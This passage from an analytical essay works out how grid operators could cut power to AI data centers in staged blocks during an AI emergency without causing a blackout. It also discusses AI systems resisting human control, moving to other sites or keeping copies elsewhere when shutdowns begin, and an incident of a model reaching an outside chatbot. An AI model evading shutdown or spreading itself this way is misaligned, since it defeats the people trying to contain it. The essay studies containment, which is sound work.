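Whether the load is large and concentrated depends on the order. A single campus draws around 1,000 MW at most today. Texas already bars new projects from connecting in a way that would let one failure cut off more than 1,000 MW, so planners there expect the grid to survive losing that much at one point. The utility would still need to check local voltage.

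Northern Virginia has enough data-center load in one place for a gigawatt-scale drop. The total was roughly 5,500 MW in May 2026 and could soon pass 6,000 MW, although an order limited to AI might cover much less. A utility's meter does not show what the computers are doing. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asks planners to find out how much of each site's load goes to AI training, answering users' requests, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary computing. Without that information, an official could not say in advance how many megawatts an AI halt would remove.

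An abrupt 5 GW cut would clearly be too large for Texas. It would exceed ERCOT's limit by more than half and, at the ratio of frequency rise to lost load recorded in 2022, raise grid frequency to 60.7 or 60.8 Hz, where generators may begin to disconnect.

In Northern Virginia, an abrupt 6 GW cut would raise frequency to only about 60.15 to 60.22 Hz. Local voltage is the greater concern, and it is hard to predict. In July 2024, a loss of 1,500 MW raised voltage to 1.07 per unit. If voltage rose in proportion to the lost load, the 3,800 MW loss of July 2026 would have pushed it well past 1.10 per unit, and generators might have started to disconnect. No cascade followed, presumably because the lost load was spread across more substations, capacitor banks disconnected, and generators absorbed reactive power. Those responses might not be enough for a 6 GW cut.

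The grid survived the loss of 3,800 MW without warning, which is good evidence that an ordered cut of the same size, on a similar morning, would not cause a blackout even without staging. It is much weaker evidence about a 6 GW cut. It is also a single case, and one success would not be surprising even if such losses caused a cascade one time in three. The loss of the first 2,970 MW also drove another 1,099 MW off the grid, so it was already large enough to grow without further orders or faults.

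A better objection is that operators can prepare for an ordered cut. For example, they could disconnect capacitor banks beforehand so that voltage starts at 0.98 per unit instead of 1.02. By the voltage formula used earlier, a strong 230-kilovolt substation could then lose about 50% more load before its voltage reached 1.10. Operators could also run more power plants at part load, so they have room to reduce output, and keep batteries ready to charge.

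If operators need 30 minutes to prepare for a single cut, no load is removed during that time. A staged halt could remove the first block immediately and the last one half an hour later, with operators preparing for each block while the previous one settles. Preparation reduces the number of stages needed, but it is a poor reason to wait and then cut everything at once.

Exceeding a limit does not make a wider outage certain, but an outage would do serious harm. If a cascade started, restoring power could take most of a day, as it did in Spain in 2025. A blackout would also interfere with the communications officials needed to manage the AI emergency, while data centers with working generators could keep computing.

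Staging the halt adds tens of minutes if the grid operator already has a plan. Without one, operators would first have to work out which breakers feed which sites and how much power each site is drawing, which could take far longer than the cuts.

### How an ordered cut differs from an accidental loss

An ordered cut doesn't need a short circuit to trigger it, and operators know when the load will drop and roughly by how much.

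Grid operators can lower generation slightly in advance, but this helps little. If operators in Texas let frequency fall to 59.95 Hz just before the cut, this would offset only about 340 MW of lost load. Getting plants ready to reduce output quickly is more useful.

However, an order could remove more load than a fault, because it applies to every site on the list, not just those whose settings are sensitive to the fault. It could also cover sites in many states at once, including places where no fault would have caused a loss. Some training jobs run across several distant data centers, so stopping one site could idle others that were supposed to stop later.

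An ordered halt would also keep the load off the grid for longer, possibly for days. In July 2026, customers returned within 30 minutes, so power plants only had to reduce output briefly. In a halt lasting days, some plants would have to shut down completely, which would remove the inertia and voltage control they provide. The following night could be harder to manage than the cut itself, because lines that already carry little power after midnight would carry even less. Operators would need enough reactors and generators to hold voltage down until the load returned.

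New ride-through rules do not solve this problem, because they have no effect if a utility opens its breaker or the owner shuts down the computers. They would only make sites outside the order less likely to disconnect too.

### Methods of staging

The simplest method is to divide the load into blocks, each smaller than the loss the grid can tolerate, with some margin because a cut can cause further losses. If those further losses were in the same proportion as in July 2026, the total would be about 1.6 times the block, so a block of roughly 950 MW would keep the total at 1,500 MW.

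Operators should wait to cut the next block until frequency is close to 60 Hz, generation and demand are back in balance, and local voltage is within its normal range. PJM needed nine minutes to restore its balance in July 2026, and Texas needed more than 12 minutes after losing about 1,600 MW in 2022. The grid recovers much faster from smaller losses. Gravois reports in *Engaging with Large Loads* that after Texas mines dropped between 102 and 432 MW, frequency typically recovered within two minutes.

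Spreading each block across regions reduces the effect on local voltage. Suppose an order covers six 1 GW campuses, each in a different eastern state. Cutting all six at once would raise frequency no more than cutting 6 GW in Virginia, and no area would lose more than 1 GW. If each local network could handle its own loss, the order might not need to be staged. Texas and the East could also cut load at the same time, since their grids are not synchronized.

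Operators would still have to check the lines between regions. When an area that exports power loses load, the flow out of it rises immediately. Gravois reports that ERCOT has already lowered the limits on some groups of lines for this reason, which forces generators behind those lines to produce less. Before an ordered cut, an operator could lower the limits on the lines out of the area about to lose load.

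Another method is to disconnect generation at the same time as the load. If a utility cuts 2,000 MW of load and 1,500 MW of generation together, the surplus is only 500 MW. Turkey's automatic scheme did something similar during the European grid split of 2021. This method controls frequency well but can make voltage problems worse, because a disconnected generator can no longer absorb reactive power. Operators would therefore do better to choose plants outside the area losing load. They should also avoid plants that take many hours to restart.

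The gentlest method is to reduce the load with software and open the breakers only when little demand remains. In trials, software cut the power use of a small cluster by 40% in about a minute. Some chips can also keep drawing power after their work has stopped, so a company could stop a dangerous model at once and let demand fall over several minutes. Opening the breakers would then serve to prevent anyone from restarting the site.

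Software control works only if people are still in charge of the software. In Musk's scenario, passwords no longer work and people have lost that control. A plan for that case has to rely on breakers that the utility controls, and therefore has to disconnect the load in blocks.

### Two illustrative schedules

The schedules below are illustrations based on recorded events and ERCOT's limit. An operating plan would require a simulation of the actual network.

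The first illustration is a halt of 6 GW in Northern Virginia, which allows for growth of about 500 MW over the data-center load there in May 2026. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load in July 2024 without a reported second wave, so the base case uses four blocks of that size, each spread over many substations. Each block would raise frequency by about 0.04 to 0.06 Hz. The blocks stop 10 minutes apart, which is slightly longer than PJM needed to rebalance after the much larger loss of 2026. The first stops immediately and the fourth 30 minutes later.

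The second example is a 5 GW halt in Texas. The base case drops the load in four blocks of 1,250 MW, each well under half of ERCOT's limit and smaller than the loss the grid withstood in 2022. Dropping each block would raise frequency to about 60.2 Hz. With 15 minutes between blocks, the last one drops 45 minutes after the first.

| Case | Block size (MW) | Blocks | Interval (minutes) | Time to last cut (minutes) |
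|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, base case | 1,500 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Virginia, margin for a second wave | 857 | 7 | 10 | 60 |
| Virginia, grid prepared in advance | 2,000 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Virginia, mild night with low demand | 750 | 8 | 15 | 105 |
| Texas, base case | 1,250 | 4 | 15 | 45 |
| Texas, larger blocks | 2,500 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Texas, small blocks | 385 | 13 | 2 | 24 |
| Texas, small blocks, slower recovery | 385 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

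If the load is cut in n blocks, the last cut comes n − 1 intervals after the first. Operators would then need one more interval for the grid to settle.

Dropping load in smaller blocks can make a halt faster. In Texas, a halt in thirteen small blocks could take about half as long as one in four large blocks, because the grid recovers from each small loss so quickly. That schedule is optimistic, because the two-minute recoveries followed isolated losses, while in a halt the same power plants would have to respond thirteen times in a row. If each recovery took five minutes, the halt would last an hour.

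The two-block schedule is the fastest for Texas, but it leaves the least room for error. Each cut would raise frequency to about 60.4 Hz. If the first cut caused another 700 MW of load to disconnect, the total load lost would reach ERCOT's limit.

In Virginia, power plants should be able to keep pace. Removing 6 GW of load over 40 minutes, including the final interval, would require them to lower output by an average of 150 MW a minute. Between 8 and 15 fast gas turbines could match that rate, although many more plants would have to take part to reduce output by the full 6 GW. Whether operators could control voltage is less certain, because each block removed would leave the lines more lightly loaded. They might find the last 1,500 MW harder to remove than the first.

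These times assume that the operator can cut each block as soon as the grid is ready. In practice, operators should decide when to cut each block from grid measurements rather than a fixed schedule. If voltage is still high after they cut the second block, they have to delay the third.

### When backup power keeps the computing running

Cutting grid power may not stop the computers. When the Virginia data centers dropped off the grid, their servers kept running on backup power. If a utility had opened its breakers to those sites instead, the grid would have had to absorb the full loss of load and the computing would have continued.

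Little public information exists on how much backup power AI training sites have. NERC asks planners to collect details of each site's on-site generation, including when the site would switch to it, but does not publish totals. The Virginia record mostly concerns a data-center market that developed before gigawatt AI campuses existed, so it would be risky to assume that training sites are built the same way.

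Owners of training sites have less reason to pay for full backup, because a training run can restart from its last saved state. Backing up a 1,000 MW site with 3 MW diesel generators would also take more than 330 of them. Sites that answer users' requests have more reason to pay for backup, because a pause would interrupt their customers. Some campuses also have their own power plants, and a campus that can run entirely on its own plant would keep running if it lost its grid connection.

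What a grid cut achieves therefore depends on the site:

| Backup at the site | Effect on the grid | Effect on the computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses the full load at once | Stops at once |
| Batteries only | Loses the full load at once | Typically stops within minutes |
| Batteries and generators for the whole site | Loses the full load at once | Continues until fuel runs out |
| Its own power plant | Loses only what the site was drawing from the grid | May continue indefinitely |

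An effective halt order would have to cover the backup equipment as well as the grid connection, so a power to instruct utilities would not be enough on its own. If the site's staff cooperate, they can stop the computers first, disable the generators and then let the utility open the breaker. If they don't, officials would need to enter the site. Under Sobel's amendment, regulations could empower officials to close the premises and turn off systems where an operator breaks the rules.

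Cutting a site's data links may be more useful in the first minutes than cutting its power. Gruetzemacher lists network shutdowns among the ways to contain an AI that is resisting control. A training run inside an isolated site could continue to draw power, so the load on the grid would barely change. But chips that answer outside requests would soon go idle and draw less power, so a network cut covering several large sites running such chips might also need staging.

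### Minutes lost against the risk of an outage

A staged halt leaves some computing running for longer. In the base case for Virginia, the blocks go after 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes, so the average megawatt runs for 15 minutes longer than it would with an abrupt cut. A simple comparison shows when this delay costs more than it saves. An abrupt cut is the better choice if:

c × T > p × B

Here c is the expected harm from each minute that all the targeted computing continues, T is the average delay in minutes, p is how much an abrupt cut increases the chance of a major blackout, and B is the harm from such a blackout. If the delay is 15 minutes and an abrupt cut adds 5 percentage points to the blackout risk, each extra minute of computing would have to do at least 1/300 as much harm as the blackout to justify the abrupt cut. If the cut added only 1 percentage point, the threshold would be 1/1,500.

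Nobody knows the true value of p, so the formula cannot settle a real case, but it shows that the answer depends as much on the AI emergency as on the grid. The formula also assumes that every megawatt is equally dangerous. If officials know which site is running the dangerous system, they can put that site in the first block, so staging does not delay its shutdown.

Half an hour is also short compared with the time people take to decide. OpenAI adopted a procedure in 2026 that requires staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). When one of OpenAI's models reached an outside chatbot that September, the job ran for about two and a half hours after its software detected the problem. A government order affecting several companies would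 probably take longer to agree. Preparing the grid during those discussions could save more time than skipping the stages afterwards.

One argument for an abrupt cut is that stages give warning. An AI that was resisting control, or a person misusing one, could see the first sites go down and move to others. Officials can reduce this risk by cutting data links before power and not announcing the order of the blocks, but they cannot remove it because the AI may already have copies elsewhere. Axios notes that powerful systems run across many computers and that there is "no single plug to pull". This also weakens the argument for an abrupt cut, since cutting power in Virginia would not affect copies in other countries.

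An abrupt cut could still be justified, but only if the danger would grow within minutes, was spread over more load than one block could cover, and could not be contained by cutting data links. The sites would also have to have little backup power, or the cut would not stop them. Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic side effects from the most severe responses if the alternative is a permanent loss of human control, but wants extremely strong confirmation of the threat first.

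Even then, operators usually have an option between cutting everything at once and following a slow schedule. In Texas, they could stop 60% of the computing immediately by removing 3,000 MW, just inside ERCOT's limit, then remove the remaining 2,000 MW as soon as frequency had fallen back.

For accidents that develop too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cutoffs that disconnect the AI if the cutoff mechanism itself fails. This is the safe choice for a single site, but if many large sites shared the same mechanism, one fault in it could remove gigawatts of load without warning, even when there was no emergency. Designers could avoid this by giving sites separate systems, or by having the mechanism stop the AI's work immediately while the chips reduce their power gradually.

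### Reconnecting the load

Restoring the load suddenly when the halt ends would create the opposite imbalance. If 5 GW came back at once in Texas, and the grid responded as strongly as it did to the 2022 loss, frequency would fall to about 59.2 or 59.3 Hz, low enough to risk automatic disconnection of other customers.

The load lost in July 2024 returned without causing significant problems. But NERC warned that an uncontrolled return could cause them in future, and that the rate at which load comes back matters as much as the rate at which generators change output. It advised grid operators to write those rates into their agreements with large customers.

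Data centers would probably start reconnecting much later after an ordered halt than they did after the Virginia losses. Sobel's amendment would require them to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they resumed operation. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should first eliminate the threat, because restoring power too early could restart the same AI. Data centers could then start in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. This would presumably also help the grid, since a site running only diagnostics should draw less power than one at full load.

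After the long gap, some power plants may have shut down and need hours to restart, and the capacitor banks that supported the original load will be out of service. Grid operators would need to bring generation back shortly before each block of load, then reconnect capacitor banks as load on the lines rises, because reconnecting them all first would push voltage too high.

Many battery systems automatically return a site to the grid when they detect normal voltage. If a utility closed the breaker to such a site, its whole load might reappear within seconds, along with extra demand from recharging the batteries. Owners should therefore disable automatic return during a halt, then switch cooling and computers back on in steps.

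At the pace of July 2026, 6 GW would come back in about 47 minutes. A return after a halt has no comparable deadline, so the grid operator can spread it over a day and stop adding load whenever frequency or voltage leaves its normal range.
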